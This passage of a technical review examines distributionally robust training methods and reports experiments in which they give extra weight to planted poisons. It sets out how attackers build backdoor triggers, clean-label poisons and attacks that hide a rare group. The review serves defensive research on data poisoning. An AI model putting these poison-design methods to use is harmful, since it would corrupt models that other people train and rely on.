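min_θ max_v (1/n) Σ_i [ v_i (θ·x_i) − ℓ*_{y_i}(v_i) ] + ρζ‖θ‖

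For fixed slopes, θ interacts with the data only through one average vector, (1/n) Σ_i v_i x_i. The algorithm therefore repeats three steps:

1. It estimates this average with a method that resists outliers, using slopes extrapolated from the previous two rounds.
2. It moves θ a limited distance in the direction that lowers the estimated objective, including the penalty.
3. It updates each slope v_i from its own example, whether or not that example is corrupted.

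The final model is a weighted average of the models from all rounds. The third step needs no protection against corrupted examples because each one affects only its own slope, whose size is limited. The number of rounds grows only in proportion to 1/√ε.

The robust average in the first step starts with equal weights on all the vectors v_i x_i. It finds the direction in which they vary most and reduces the weight of those farthest out in that direction, repeating this until it has removed a fraction of about 2ε of the total weight. A high loss alone is therefore not enough to discard an example. A mislabeled but otherwise ordinary photograph gives a vector of ordinary length, so it may well be kept, but its effect on the average is also limited.

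If the clean inputs have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, the trained model satisfies, with high probability,

worst-case loss of θ̂ ≤ lowest worst-case loss + C · σζ‖θ*‖ · √ε

where θ* is now the model with the lowest worst-case loss. The number of examples must be at least of order d log d/ε, with a further factor that depends on how large the parameters may be. The error has no other dependence on dimension, though ‖θ*‖ may itself be large. Li and colleagues remove that factor for support vector machines, a type of linear classifier, by assuming that the clean inputs are sufficiently spread out. The error is then of order ε^(1/4), or about 0.32 instead of 0.1 at ε = 1%, before constants.

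Li and colleagues describe this as the first rigorous guarantee with an efficient algorithm for handling contamination and distribution shift together. The guarantee covers linear models with convex Lipschitz losses, and shifts in the inputs. They leave nonconvex losses, which deep networks have, to future work. They support the method with proofs, so its practical performance remains an open question.

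### One ambiguity set or two models

Li and colleagues argue that the 2023 method is better suited to outliers in the test data than to contaminated training data. They also make three technical criticisms of it, about dimension, mean estimation and the limit as the radius goes to zero.

The criticism about dimension is only partly right. For linear models, the only ones Li and colleagues' method covers, the 2023 bound on the effect of contamination does not grow with d, and both methods have an error of order √ε. The criticism is stronger for sampling error, because on the order of d log d/ε examples is far fewer than a distance of √d · n^(−1/d) would require. Nietert and colleagues show that a smaller radius can suffice under stronger assumptions, and they list better sampling guarantees as future work. Their efficient method for the low-dimensional case handles only added outliers, whereas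 Li and colleagues allow an adversary to replace clean examples.

Li and colleagues consider estimating a mean, one of the most basic tasks in robust statistics, with squared distance as the loss. They prove that the 2023 objective is then infinite for W_1, whatever the estimate. But their proof leaves out the set G, and the 2023 theory already excludes this loss for W_1. Li and colleagues' own objective is also infinite for a squared loss whenever its W_1 radius is positive.

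The 2023 theory covers the squared loss with W_2, which averages squared distances, so the claim of an infinite objective does not apply to the published method. But the method's guarantee for this task is poor. If the only assumption is bounded variance, its bound on the squared error is of order ρ² + d, which stays large even as ε approaches zero. A dedicated robust estimator has a squared error of order ε when there is no other perturbation.

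The last charge is that the 2023 objective turns into something like CVaR as the radius shrinks to zero. Without G, the limit is

(1 − ε) · CVaR_{1−ε} + ε · (highest possible loss)

For the version that Nietert and colleagues actually compute, the limit is CVaR_{1−ε} alone if σ also goes to infinity. Li and colleagues conclude that the method is not robust to outliers in the training data even when there is no shift.

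That conclusion requires dropping the assumption that makes the method robust. Li and colleagues describe the moment limits as a computational aid that is not part of the original definition. But the 2023 definition includes G, and the paper says that such assumptions are necessary for meaningful guarantees. If σ is finite, the adversary can give only a little weight to outliers very far from the center. Even without that limit, CVaR_{1−ε} is much milder than the CVaR used to protect small groups. In the illustration, it gives the poisons 4.2% of the weight, compared with 4% under ERM.

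The criticism is fair if nobody can supply a credible limit on σ, because the method then has no basis for rejecting outliers, as Chan and colleagues found for DRO in general. With a credible limit, the method can handle contamination and distribution shift with one ambiguity set. Li and colleagues note that this set contains the shifted test distribution if the contamination is at most ε and the shift is at most ρ. If the test distribution also lies in G, the 2023 theorem directly bounds the excess risk on it.

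The separate model has clearer practical advantages for linear problems, where it needs a smaller sample and protects against a stronger adversary. It also lets the learner clean the data without becoming more pessimistic about the test distribution. But cleaning the data once beforehand may not be enough. Nietert and colleagues centered standard Wasserstein DRO on an estimate from a robust filter and found the resulting risk "highly suboptimal". Li and colleagues instead filter again in every round, after multiplying the inputs by the current slopes.

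### Why moderate outliers do the most harm

Outliers do the most harm when they are far enough from the clean data to have a large effect but not so far that the method can detect them. Suppose the clean data have a variance of at most 1 in every direction. A fraction ε of outliers at distance t moves the mean by εt and adds about εt² to the variance. The outliers can be detected from the variance once εt² is much larger than 1, so the most harmful distance is around 1/√ε. The resulting error is around √ε, which is why √ε appears in both guarantees. At ε = 4%, the outliers lie 5 units away and move the mean by 0.2.

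The 2023 method shows the same pattern. Suppose there are 96 clean examples, each about 3.2 units from the center (a mean squared distance of 10), and four high-loss poisons. Let σ² be 20 and let the radius be close to zero. The adversary can give each example at most 1/96 of the weight and must keep the weighted mean squared distance at or below 20. The largest weight the poisons can have then depends on how far away they are:

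| Distance of the poisons | Largest weight of the poisons | Weight × distance | Weight × distance under ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 4.2% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.4% | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.01 | 40 |

The weight of the poisoned examples times their distance roughly measures their influence on a linear model. This product peaks at about 0.66, when the poisoned examples are nearly 16 units away, about five times as far as a typical clean example. Up to that distance, the method protects no better than ERM, but past it the protection improves quickly. Testing only with extreme outliers will therefore make the method look better than testing with outliers at varied distances.

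Li and colleagues describe outliers that are moderate in a different sense. In high dimensions, nearly all examples from a standard normal distribution lie about √d from the center. If an attacker puts every outlier at one point at that distance, distance from the center doesn't distinguish outliers from clean examples. Trimming by loss can even move the estimate further towards the outliers. If training starts from the contaminated mean, the estimate is already shifted towards them, so the clean examples on the opposite side have the highest losses and are discarded.

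The robust average can detect this attack because it measures variance in one direction at a time. With d = 100 and ε = 4%, the outliers lie 10 units away. The variance of the data is about 4.8 in their direction and about 1 in other directions.

### Measuring distance through the loss

Ordinary distance may not reflect how much a change in the data affects the model's loss. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, give an example in which an error in one coordinate raises the loss far more than an error in another, so a tiny movement in the first coordinate can change the loss a great deal. Conversely, when the loss is a sum of separate terms for each coordinate, two distributions that differ only in how the coordinates depend on each other always have the same expected loss, even if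 the Wasserstein distance between them is large.

Fang and colleagues define the ambiguity set by expected losses instead. Given a reference estimate R(θ) of each model's expected loss, their set contains every distribution Q that satisfies

E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)] ≤ R(θ) + r for every permitted θ

along with a limit on the mean squared size of the data. The necessary margin r shrinks roughly as 1/√n, whatever the number of dimensions in the data, so it avoids the n^(−1/d) problem. But this margin covers errors in estimating the clean distribution's losses. The guarantee is about performance on that distribution, not on a shifted one.

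The worst-case loss can exceed R(θ) by at most r, so protection against outliers has to come from the reference estimate. For corrupted data, Fang and colleagues use a median of means, a standard estimator that divides the data into blocks, averages the losses in each block and takes the median of those averages. As long as most blocks contain no outliers, making the outliers more extreme can change the result only slightly. Fang and colleagues tested their framework on regression with corrupted data and report that it performed strongly on new data compared with existing approaches.

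A rare group can also have no effect on the median, for the same reason. If we divide the illustration's 100 examples into 25 blocks of four, the poisons and rare examples can affect at most ten blocks. At least 15 blocks contain only common examples, so the median is 0.1 whatever the losses of the poisons or the rare group. The true average over the clean examples is 0.19.

### Rare groups, networks and backdoors

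Distance provides information that loss does not, but it isn't enough to determine whether an unusual example is legitimate. A rare group with 4% of the data, 5 units from the rest, has the same effect on the mean and variance as an equal number of poisoned examples in the same place. Li and colleagues' robust average can remove about 2ε of the weight. At ε = 1%, that would be about 96 of the Waterbirds training images, more than the 56 that show waterbirds on land.

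Their guarantee would allow such a loss, because it concerns the average over the clean data. If the constants in the bound were 1, the error at ε = 1% would be 0.1, and a group with 1% of the data could account for all of that error if its loss were 10 units higher than necessary.

Wasserstein DRO also protects against a different kind of shift, in which the inputs move rather than the proportions of the subpopulations. In the linear models above, the adversary cannot change labels, so no radius covers a change in the share of each label. About 23% of the Waterbirds training images show waterbirds. If the worst group consists only of waterbirds, a test on that group alone lies outside every ambiguity set of this kind.

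The experiments behind these methods provide little evidence about deep networks or backdoors. Nietert and colleagues used simple regression and classification tasks, and Fang and colleagues used inventory planning and regression. Their efficient algorithms rely on convex programs that do not carry over to deep networks. Nietert and colleagues mention related work by Bennouna, Van Parys and others, including a 2023 paper on neural networks. But Li and colleagues note that the ambiguity sets in this line of work can amplify the influence of high-loss training examples.

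Backdoors are also a problem for any method based on distance between raw inputs. A small trigger changes only a few pixels, so the poisoned image may be as close to the clean images as they are to each other. Distances between a network's internal features might reveal the trigger, but the network would have learned those features partly from the poisoned images.

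## Restricting which examples may be given more weight

CVaR can give extra weight to any set of high-loss examples, even if they have nothing in common except wrong labels. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) argues that no real test population would consist of such a set, so the worst case should exclude it. Its method, BR-DRO, doesn't need group labels for the training examples, as group DRO does. It requires only that a simple rule can separate a group's members from the other examples.

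### Groups that a simple rule can describe

In Waterbirds, the label and the background define four groups, so specifying one group takes two bits. If 1% of the labels are wrong at random and the errors can't be predicted from the images, specifying which 48 of the 4,795 images are mislabeled takes about 380 bits. A weighting rule limited to a small number of bits can therefore pick out the waterbirds on land but not the label errors.

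BR-DRO treats training as a game between a learner and an adversary. The adversary here is the part of the training procedure that chooses the weights, not a person who tampers with the data. It may use only weighting functions from the set

W(γ) = { E_{w∼δ}[w] : KL(δ‖π) ≤ γ }

Here π is a distribution over weighting functions, fixed in advance, that makes simple functions likely. The adversary chooses another distribution, δ, and uses the average weighting function under it. The KL divergence measures how much information it takes to describe δ to someone who already knows π, and γ is the upper limit on this divergence. In one example, the weighting function is linear and π favors small parameters θ_w. The divergence is then ‖θ_w‖² plus a constant, so γ limits the size of the parameters.

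BR-DRO assumes that only the groups' shares change between training and use, and that W(γ) contains a membership rule for every group even when γ is small. The researchers argue that the second assumption suits neural networks, which tend to rely on simple features that work for most of the data. In Waterbirds, the background that misleads a network also helps identify the images it gets wrong.

The training algorithm repeats three steps:

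1. For each example, the adversary takes the label and the features from the learner's last layer, and outputs a weight w between 0 and 1.
2. The adversary adjusts its parameters to increase E[(ℓ − η)·w] minus a penalty on its own complexity. This raises the weights of examples with losses above the threshold η and lowers the others, as far as a simple function can.
3. The learner takes a gradient step to lower the weighted loss.

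Suppose the four poisons in the 100-example illustration are instead scattered label errors, and the only simple rule available separates the six rare examples from the other 94. With α = 0.10, no example can have more than 10% of the weight, so the six rare examples get 60% and the adversary must spread the remaining 40% evenly over the other 94. The four errors together get 1.7%, compared with 40% under CVaR. The weights are the same in the reversed case, so this protection does not require errors to have higher losses than rare examples.

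However, the adversary sees the labels as well as the features. Once the network can distinguish the two kinds of bird, "looks like a landbird but has the label waterbird" is also a simple rule, and it picks out label errors. Whether BR-DRO ignores scattered errors therefore depends on what the network has learned and how strong the complexity penalty is. The researchers acknowledge that if the adversary can still separate mislabeled examples from the rest, it will probably give them extra weight and the learner will memorize them.

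Their main theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns sampling error. If the loss is at most M and the model has d parameters, the learned model's worst-case risk over W(γ) exceeds the lowest possible by at most about

(M/α) · √((γ + d log n)/n)

up to constants and smaller terms. A smaller budget γ reduces the error, but for a network with more parameters than training examples, the term with d makes the bound uninformative. A separate result covers a class of smooth weighting functions. It limits how much worse the learned model can be, under any permitted weighting, than the best model for that weighting. The limit is proportional to the maximum size of the weighting functions, so a tighter constraint makes the solution less pessimistic.

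### Results with random label errors

On the original datasets, BR-DRO had about the same worst-group accuracy as JTT, which trains a second model on extra copies of the examples that a first model misclassifies. The table shows the version of BR-DRO that uses an information penalty:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.0% | 46.9% | 57.2% |
| CVaR | 75.5% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
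| JTT | 86.6% | 81.3% | 69.4% |
| BR-DRO | 86.3% | 80.9% | 68.7% |
| Group DRO | 91.1% | 88.4% | 70.0% |

The researchers then added random label errors at several rates to the training sets of Waterbirds and CelebA. They report that BR-DRO had significantly higher worst-group accuracy than JTT and the other methods on both datasets. JTT had done about as well as BR-DRO without the added errors, so this is good evidence that the constraint helps with random errors.

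Two further tests support the proposed mechanism. In the first, the researchers took the 10% of examples that each method weighted most heavily and measured what share came from the rare groups in Waterbirds and CelebA. The share was much higher for BR-DRO than for CVaR and, by the end of training, higher than for JTT. Weakening BR-DRO's constraint brought its results close to CVaR's. The second test used artificial data with known label errors. JTT gave extra weight mainly to the mislabeled examples, while BR-DRO, with an adversary limited to a few features, gave it only to the minority group.

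These gains still depend on group labels, because the results in the table come from tuning on validation data that has them. When tuned on average accuracy instead, this version of BR-DRO reached 69.3% on Waterbirds and 52.4% on CelebA. JTT fell further, to 62.7% and 42.1%.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization*, also use a trained classifier in place of group labels. Their method, Q-Diversity, has an "assigner" that places each example in a majority or a minority group while a second network learns the main task. A penalty keeps the mix of labels in each inferred group close to that of the whole dataset. The method also creates training examples by blending pairs that include at least one example from the inferred minority.

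On MultiNLI, Q-Diversity reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.7% without group labels in either the training or the validation data, compared with 76.6% for group DRO with labels in both. When Wu and colleagues randomly flipped training labels, Q-Diversity kept a higher worst-group accuracy than ERM and group DRO, while JTT did poorly even when few labels were flipped. The test does not isolate the effect of restricting the groups, because Q-Diversity also blends examples, which may itself make a network less likely to memorize wrong labels.

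### Subtracting the loss that no model can remove

Restricting the worst case to plausible groups is not enough if one of those groups has noisier labels than the others. In an experiment by Piratla and colleagues, group DRO had correct group labels and still put all of its weight on a large group with 20% of its labels flipped. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose comparing groups by excess loss, or regret. This is the model's loss on a distribution P minus the lowest loss that any permitted model could achieve there:

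Regret_P(θ) = E_P[ℓ(θ; z)] − min_{θ′} E_P[ℓ(θ′; z)]

Minimax regret optimization picks the model whose largest regret over the ambiguity set is smallest.

Suppose a large group has 20% of its labels flipped at random, so that no model can get its cross-entropy below about 0.50. A rare group has clean labels, and some model could reduce its loss to zero. Training has to choose between two models:

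| Model | Loss, noisy group | Loss, rare group | Excess loss, noisy group | Excess loss, rare group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Group DRO selects A, because A's worst loss is 0.50 and B's is 0.53. Under A, it gives the most weight to the noisy group, although no model can do better on that group. Minimax regret selects B, because B's largest excess loss is 0.05 and A's is 0.45. Under A, it puts the weight on the rare group, because a better model could remove that group's loss. Neither choice depends on the groups' sizes.

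Agarwal and Zhang use an even simpler problem to prove that the two rules can disagree. One must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as a single estimate of the means of two distributions. The first distribution always gives 0.1, and the second gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Under squared error, the estimate 0.3 has expected losses of 0.04 on the first distribution and 0.29 on the second, while 0.6 has expected losses of 0.25 and 0.26. DRO chooses 0.6 because its worst-case loss is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. But 0.6 has a regret of 0.21 on the first distribution, while the regret of 0.3 is at most 0.03 on either distribution.

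They also give a case in which DRO arguably makes the better choice. One model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two distributions, and a second has losses of just over 0.5 on the first and 0.4 on the second. A third has zero loss on the first distribution but a loss of 1 on the second. Regret is measured against the best model on each distribution, so the first two models both have a regret of about 0.5 on the first distribution. DRO picks the second model, but minimax regret picks the first because its largest regret is slightly smaller. Without the third model, which nobody would use, minimax regret would also pick the second.

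The learner must estimate the lowest possible loss from the training data. Agarwal and Zhang do this by finding the best model for each permitted weighting of the sample and subtracting its loss. This works if the models are too simple to memorize label errors. A large network trained only on the noisy group could memorize every flipped label. The estimated lowest loss would then be zero, and the excess loss would equal the raw loss. The learner could use held-out data instead, but a rare group may have too few examples for a reliable estimate.

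The choice of ambiguity set still matters under minimax regret. If the set includes a distribution made up only of mislabeled examples, some model may fit those wrong labels perfectly, and subtracting its loss of zero changes nothing. Mislabeled examples cause irreducible loss only when they are mixed with correctly labeled examples that the model cannot distinguish from them. Minimax regret can therefore supplement a restriction to plausible groups, but it cannot replace one.

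If the loss is bounded and Lipschitz, and no distribution in the set gives an example more than B times its original weight, the learned model's largest regret exceeds the lowest possible by at most order B/√n. Covering the smallest group in Waterbirds requires a B of about 86. With n = 4,795 images, B/√n is about 1.2 before constants, which is too large to be useful for a two-class problem. The bound improves to order B/n for squared error with a convex class of models, but the predictions of deep networks do not form a convex class.

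### Whether rare examples stay hard more consistently

A different argument is that rare examples have persistently high losses, while mislabeled examples have them only intermittently. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) suggest this explanation for their results with noisy labels in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They train several networks, each with a different degree of CVaR, and measure uncertainty by how much the networks disagree. At each step, one network trains only on the half of the batch with the highest losses, another trains on the whole batch, and the others train on fractions in between.

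In the noise experiment, the researchers gave 10% or 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images random wrong labels and trained ensembles of five networks. For a control ensemble, they gave extra weight to randomly chosen examples instead of high-loss ones. The scores below are from the main test. They give the probability that an ensemble is more uncertain about a random image from another dataset than about a random CIFAR-10 test image, so guessing would score 50%. The last column is the average test accuracy of the individual networks.

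| Ensemble, 20% wrong labels | Street-number images | CIFAR-100 images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random extra weight | 83.8% | 78.9% | 82.7% |
| Ordinary training | 83.7% | 81.7% | 84.4% |
| High-loss extra weight | 88.9% | 83.6% | 84.7% |

With 10% wrong labels, the ensemble that emphasized high losses again beat the control, by 3.5 points on street numbers and 2.2 on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues conclude that choosing examples by loss remains useful despite the errors. They reason that mislabeled examples have erratic losses, so they are unlikely to dominate the selection from one pass through the data to the next. A rare group's losses stay high because the group is underrepresented, so training selects its members more consistently.

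The scores do not establish that explanation because they measure uncertainty and accuracy, not which examples the networks selected. The experiment also had no rare groups, and its weighting was mild. When a network trains on half of each batch, no example can have more than twice its ordinary weight, so 20% wrong labels could receive at most 40% of the total weight, even if all of them were selected. With an α of 1.2%, as in Waterbirds, they could receive all of it.

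The claim about erratic losses also conflicts with Shen and Sanghavi's finding that networks fit wrong labels late, which suggests that losses on mislabeled examples stay high until the network memorizes them. How long a loss stays high might still distinguish label errors from rare examples at some stage of training, but showing that would require tracking known examples of both in the same run.

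### Deliberate poisons

The noise experiments above all used random label errors, so we can only infer how these methods would respond to deliberate poisons. The main difference is that an attacker can give poisons something in common, such as a backdoor trigger or the same wrong label on one kind of bird. Some defenses look for this regularity by clustering examples, but with these methods it could make the poisons look like a legitimate group.

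For BR-DRO, the rule "has the trigger and the label waterbird" can be as simple as the rule "shows a land background and has the label waterbird". If the four poisons in the illustration share a trigger that the adversary can detect, it can select them as easily as it can select the six rare examples. The adversary then gives the poisons as much weight as CVaR does, 40% at α = 0.10.

The adversary may be less able to single out examples with a small trigger than this suggests, because it relies on the learner's features. Those features may contain little information about the trigger until the network starts to detect it. Once the network has learned the attacker's rule, the poisons' losses are low, so selecting them would not raise the weighted loss. The extra weight may therefore matter only while the network detects the trigger but does not yet predict the attacker's label. An attack on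 a recognizable group is not limited in this way, because the features that identify the group are probably available from the start.

Q-Diversity provides some evidence that a learned grouping can use a pattern like a trigger. Wu and colleagues tested it on movie reviews in which the word "so" appeared at the start of 95% of the negative training reviews and 5% of the positive ones. They compare the added word to a backdoor trigger, though the labels were genuine. Worst-group accuracy was 2.2% with ERM, 35.0% with JTT and 68.2% with Q-Diversity, which was about as accurate as group DRO with true group labels. The assigner could also use such a pattern to put poisons in the minority group, where they would get extra weight and be blended into new examples. The penalty on label mix offers some protection, because poisons that all carry one label cannot form a minority group by themselves without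 incurring it. But it also discourages the assigner from isolating a legitimate group with only one label.

Excess loss also does not distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones when the poison follows a consistent rule. A model can learn the attacker's rule and reduce the loss on the poisoned examples to nearly zero, so almost all of their loss counts as excess. By this measure, a backdoor looks like a rare group that the model has not yet learned.

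An attacker could also exploit the subtraction to hide a real rare group. Suppose a model gives the 56 waterbirds on land only a 5% probability of being waterbirds. Their average loss is then 3.0, and a better model could remove nearly all of it. The attacker adds 48 similar images labeled "landbird". If models cannot tell the two sets apart, the average loss over all 104 images is 1.64, and no model can get it below 0.69. The excess loss falls from 3.0 to 0.95, although the model is just as wrong about the real waterbirds. Even the best model for the combined images would give the real waterbirds only a 54% probability of being waterbirds.

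Persistently high loss is no safer as a test, because an attacker can repeat the same wrong association in every poisoned example. If the network is slow to learn that association, the losses stay high from one pass to the next, which is the pattern Wang and colleagues attribute to minorities. Clean-label poisons made from rare-group images are even harder to separate from genuine rare-group examples, since they may share the group's background, correct label and high losses.

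## Evidence that group-robust training and poisoning defenses work against each other

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested the conflict directly by planting poisons in Waterbirds and CelebA, datasets whose rare groups are known. This let them count how many poisons a group-robust method selects and how many rare examples a poisoning defense removes. They started from networks pretrained on a large general collection of photographs and ran each experiment three times.

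### Poisons that resemble the rarest group

The attacker in these experiments knows which groups are easy to learn and designs the poisons accordingly. For the backdoor on Waterbirds, the attacker adds a trigger, a small white square near one corner, to photographs of landbirds on land and labels them "waterbird". These poisons have the same label and background as the rarest group, waterbirds on land, but show the wrong kind of bird. On CelebA, where the rarest group is blond men, the poisons are photographs of men without blond hair that carry the trigger and the label "blond". The attack that targets a single group uses similar wrong labels without a trigger.

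The clean-label attack alters genuine photographs of waterbirds on land so that the model will misclassify five chosen photographs of landbirds. At a contamination rate of 1%, it leaves only about eight of the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land unaltered.

The main experiments cover two methods that try to help rare groups without group labels. One is JTT. The other is GEORGE, which Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, designed for classes that contain unlabeled subclasses. They give the example of a model that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. It did much worse on patients without a chest drain, who matter most because a drain is the usual treatment. GEORGE works in four steps:

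1. Train a model by ERM on the ordinary class labels.
2. Take each training example's features from the layer before the output, and compress them to fewer dimensions.
3. Divide each class into clusters of examples with similar features.
4. Train a second model by group DRO, with the clusters as groups.

If a model makes more mistakes on one subclass than on another in the same class, its features for the two must differ, so GEORGE may be able to separate them by clustering. On four image tasks, GEORGE reduced the error rate on the worst subclass by 22% on average, while group DRO with the true subclass labels reduced it by 51%.

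The same applies to poisons. The model represents a landbird labeled "waterbird" differently from most waterbirds, so clustering can separate it from them. But a model that relies on the background also represents a waterbird on land much like a landbird, so the mislabeled landbird and the waterbird on land may end up in the same cluster. Sohoni and colleagues assume that subclasses are meaningful rather than arbitrary sets of examples, but poisons with a shared trigger can also meet that condition.

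### What the methods select

The next table shows the percentage of each kind of training example that each method selected for extra weight. JTT selects the examples that its first model misclassified, and GEORGE selects those in the smallest cluster. The second rare group is landbirds on water.

| Method, dataset and attack | Poisons | Rarest group | Second rare group | Common groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
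| JTT, Waterbirds, backdoor | 98.5% | 94.6% | 36.9% | 5.0% |
| JTT, Waterbirds, attack on one group | 98.2% | 94.6% | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| JTT, Waterbirds, clean-label | 100% | 96.2% | 35.3% | 5.4% |
| JTT, CelebA, backdoor | 99.9% | 96.7% | – | 9.8% |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds, backdoor | 98.5% | 93.4% | – | 12.5% |

Both methods found nearly all of the rarest group, as intended, but also an even larger share of the poisons. Letting GEORGE choose the number of clusters did not help, because it still produced a small cluster made up mostly of poisons and waterbirds on land.

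The common groups are large, so even small percentages of them add many images to JTT's error set. In the first row, the set contains roughly 47 poisons, 53 waterbirds on land, 68 landbirds on water and 225 common images. JTT repeats each of these images 100 times when training the second model. This raises the poisons' share of the total weight from 1% to about 11%, nearly as much as the 12% that goes to the rarest group.

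JTT does worse on Spawrious, another benchmark for misleading correlations. Across three of its datasets, JTT selected between 97% and 100% of the poisons for extra weight, but at most 10% of any legitimate group.

### What the extra weight does for the attacker

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared three versions of each method to isolate the effect of selecting poisons. The standard version runs as designed. The "ideal" version removes all poisons from the selected set but keeps them in the training data at their ordinary weight. The "worst" version adds every poison to the selected set.

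| Method, dataset and attack | Attack success, standard | Attack success, ideal | Worst-group accuracy, standard | Worst-group accuracy, ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds, backdoor | 20.4% | 0.5% | 78.0% | 81.4% |
| JTT, Waterbirds, attack on one group | 31.4% | 0.8% | 61.6% | 82.3% |
| JTT, Waterbirds, clean-label | 20.0% | 13.3% | 76.1% | 75.9% |
| JTT, CelebA, backdoor | 97.7% | 0.3% | 79.3% | 79.2% |
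| GEORGE, Waterbirds, backdoor | 15.8% | 0.4% | 77.3% | 79.3% |

The worst version was usually no better for the attacker than the standard version, because the methods had already selected almost every poisoned example. On CelebA, for example, the attack success rate was 97.7% with both versions.

The CelebA result is also the most troubling for anyone who relies on the usual measures, because neither worst-group nor average accuracy would have revealed a backdoor that worked almost every time. Worst-group accuracy was the same whether or not the poisons got extra weight, and average accuracy differed by only one point. The attack on one group is easier to notice. On Waterbirds, it cut JTT's worst-group accuracy, which JTT is meant to improve, to about the level of ERM.

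The clean-label result is much weaker evidence. With five target photographs in each of three runs, success rates of 20.0% and 13.3% correspond to three and two misclassifications out of 15. A repeat with 100 targets gave 8.6% for standard JTT and 5.6% for the ideal version, a more reliable difference but still a small one.

The conflict persisted when the researchers changed the settings. On Waterbirds, the backdoor's success rate under JTT rose from 3.5% with 0.4% poisons to 59.8% with 2%, although the latter figure varied enormously between runs. A larger network raised it to 70.6% with 1% poisons. The attack still succeeded 66.6% of the time with 20 copies of each selected example instead of 100, even though this would lower the poisons' share of the weight to about 8%. The researchers found this surprising, and it shows that an attack's success does not depend only on the poisons' share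 of the weight.

### Comparison with ordinary training

The ideal version of JTT gives poisons less weight than ERM does, so it is not a substitute for ERM. On Waterbirds, it leaves each poison in the data once but repeats about 350 other images 100 times, which reduces the poisons' share of the weight from 1% under ERM to about 0.1%. Backdoors can also succeed without reweighting. In Shen and Sanghavi's experiments, they worked at least 96% of the time under ERM with only 0.5% poisons. The contrast between 97.7% and 0.3% on CelebA therefore shows what happens when JTT selects the poisons, but not how much more vulnerable a user becomes by switching from ERM to JTT.

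Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues make that comparison for the attack on one group, using CelebA:

| Contamination rate | Attack success, JTT | Attack success, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, JTT | Worst-group accuracy, ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 82.2% | 43.3% |
| 0.5% | 6.3% | 0.1% | 83.3% | 41.1% |
| 1% | 14.1% | 0.1% | 77.9% | 45.0% |
| 2% | 46.8% | 0.3% | 48.2% | 45.6% |

JTT is more vulnerable than ERM, but there is still a good case for using it when contamination is low. At a contamination rate of 0.5%, the attack reduces the target group's accuracy by 6.3%, while JTT's worst-group accuracy is about twice that of ERM, so someone who cares most about the worst group would still prefer JTT. At 2%, JTT loses most of its advantage and suffers serious damage that ERM avoids.

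A second comparison used AFR, which reweights examples when it retrains part of a network. With 1% poisons, AFR had higher worst-group accuracy than ERM (78.4% vs. 70.0%) but also a higher attack success rate (14.4% vs. 5.3%). The paper's text and table caption differ on whether this test used MultiNLI or CelebA, but ERM's accuracy fits MultiNLI better.

ERM's resistance in the CelebA test depends on the size of the target group, and ERM can be vulnerable when the attacker chooses a small one. The common groups that the attacker mislabels in CelebA contain tens of thousands of photographs, so even with 2% poisons, a large majority of their labels are still correct. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, introduced this type of attack and aimed it at much smaller sets of similar examples. With 126 poisons, they raised the error rate on one subpopulation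 of CIFAR-10 to 74% under ordinary training, while accuracy on other images stayed about the same. They also prove that, under some assumptions, models that base each prediction on nearby training examples cannot defend against such attacks.

### How hard the poisons must be to learn

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also varied the group from which the attacker makes the CelebA backdoor poisons. In each case the attacker adds the trigger and switches the label. The table compares JTT's attack success rate with the group's average loss when there are no poisons:

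| Photographs used to make the poisons | Average loss of the group | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Men, not blond | 0.07 | 97.7% |
| Women, not blond | 0.16 | 97.4% |
| Blond women | 0.79 | 91.2% |
| Blond men | 1.90 | 0.1% |

A photograph that the model classifies easily becomes hard to fit once its label is wrong. An average loss of 0.07 means the model typically assigns a probability of 93% to the correct label. That leaves 7% for the wrong label, so a poisoned example has a loss of about 2.7. This is higher than the loss of 1.90 for genuine blond men, as in the original case of the 100-example illustration.

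For blond men, by contrast, the model typically gives "blond" a probability of only 15%, so it already predicts the wrong label. It can fit these poisons without learning anything about the trigger, and the attack fails. This suggests that a backdoor poison with a wrong label doesn't work if it is too easy to fit, because the model learns little from an example when it would predict the attacker's label anyway.

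But poisons don't seem to need a higher loss than the rarest group to succeed. The attack worked 91% of the time with poisons made from blond women. If the model's confidence is similar across blond women, these poisons start with a loss of about 0.6, well below that of blond men. In that case, a method that trims by loss could remove the blond men and keep the poisons. This is an inference, because the researchers report only group averages.

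An attacker doesn't need to know about the groups. On CelebA, poisons made from random members of one class had an attack success rate against JTT of 90.7% for one class and 97.3% for the other, compared with at most 0.5% when the poisons were kept out of the selected set.

### A theorem about which losses are higher

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result. It concerns the first model in a method like JTT, for data with two classes and one misleading feature that has two values, such as the background. Let μ_c be the average probability this model gives to the correct label in some legitimate group. The attacker makes poisons by switching the labels in the group the model fits best, and μ_p is the average probability the model gives to these wrong labels.

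The first step is to show that μ_p is lower than μ_c for every legitimate group. With two classes, the probabilities of the two labels sum to one, so if the best-fitted group averages 0.95, the poisons made from it average 0.05. The proof assumes that the model fits the best legitimate group better than it fits switched-label copies of any group, which the researchers justify by the small number of poisons. But this assumption is equivalent to the conclusion. Switched-label copies of a group average 1 − μ_c, and 0.95 exceeds 1 − μ_c exactly when μ_c exceeds 0.05.

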